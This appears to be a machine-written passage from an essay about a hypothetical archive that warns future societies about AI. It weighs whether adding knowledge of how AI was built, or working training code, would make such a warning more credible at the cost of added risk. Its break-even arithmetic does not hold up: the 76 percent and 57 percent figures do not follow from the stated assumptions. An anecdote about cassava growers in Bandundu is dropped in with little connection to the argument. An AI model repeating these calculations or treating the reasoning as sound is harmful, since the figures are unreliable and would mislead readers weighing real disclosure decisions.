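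Knowing how AI was built might also help people who would have heeded the warning anyway, by showing them what to do. If the chance of being heeded stayed at 30 percent and adding this knowledge raised the starting risk by a tenth, a heeded warning would have to cut the risk by about 76 percent, instead of half, for the addition to break even. The addition would also roughly break even if 40 percent of societies heeded the warning and those societies cut their risk by 57 percent.

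Including the code used to train an AI probably wouldn't make a warning 50% more convincing. The cassava growers in Bandundu had heard that short soaking was linked to paralysis, and still took shortcuts because they needed the money. Sceptical officials would probably find an account of what the old machines did more persuasive than the code that produced them, which many officials couldn't read.

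An archivist could apply the same test to each item. An account of the failures adds little to the risk, so even a small gain in credibility would justify it. A page explaining that the machines learned from examples, and roughly how, might raise the risk by 2 percent, and would be worth including if it raised the chance that the warning is heeded to just 33 percent. Working code is harder to justify, unless it is already so easy to find in other archives that another copy would hardly matter.
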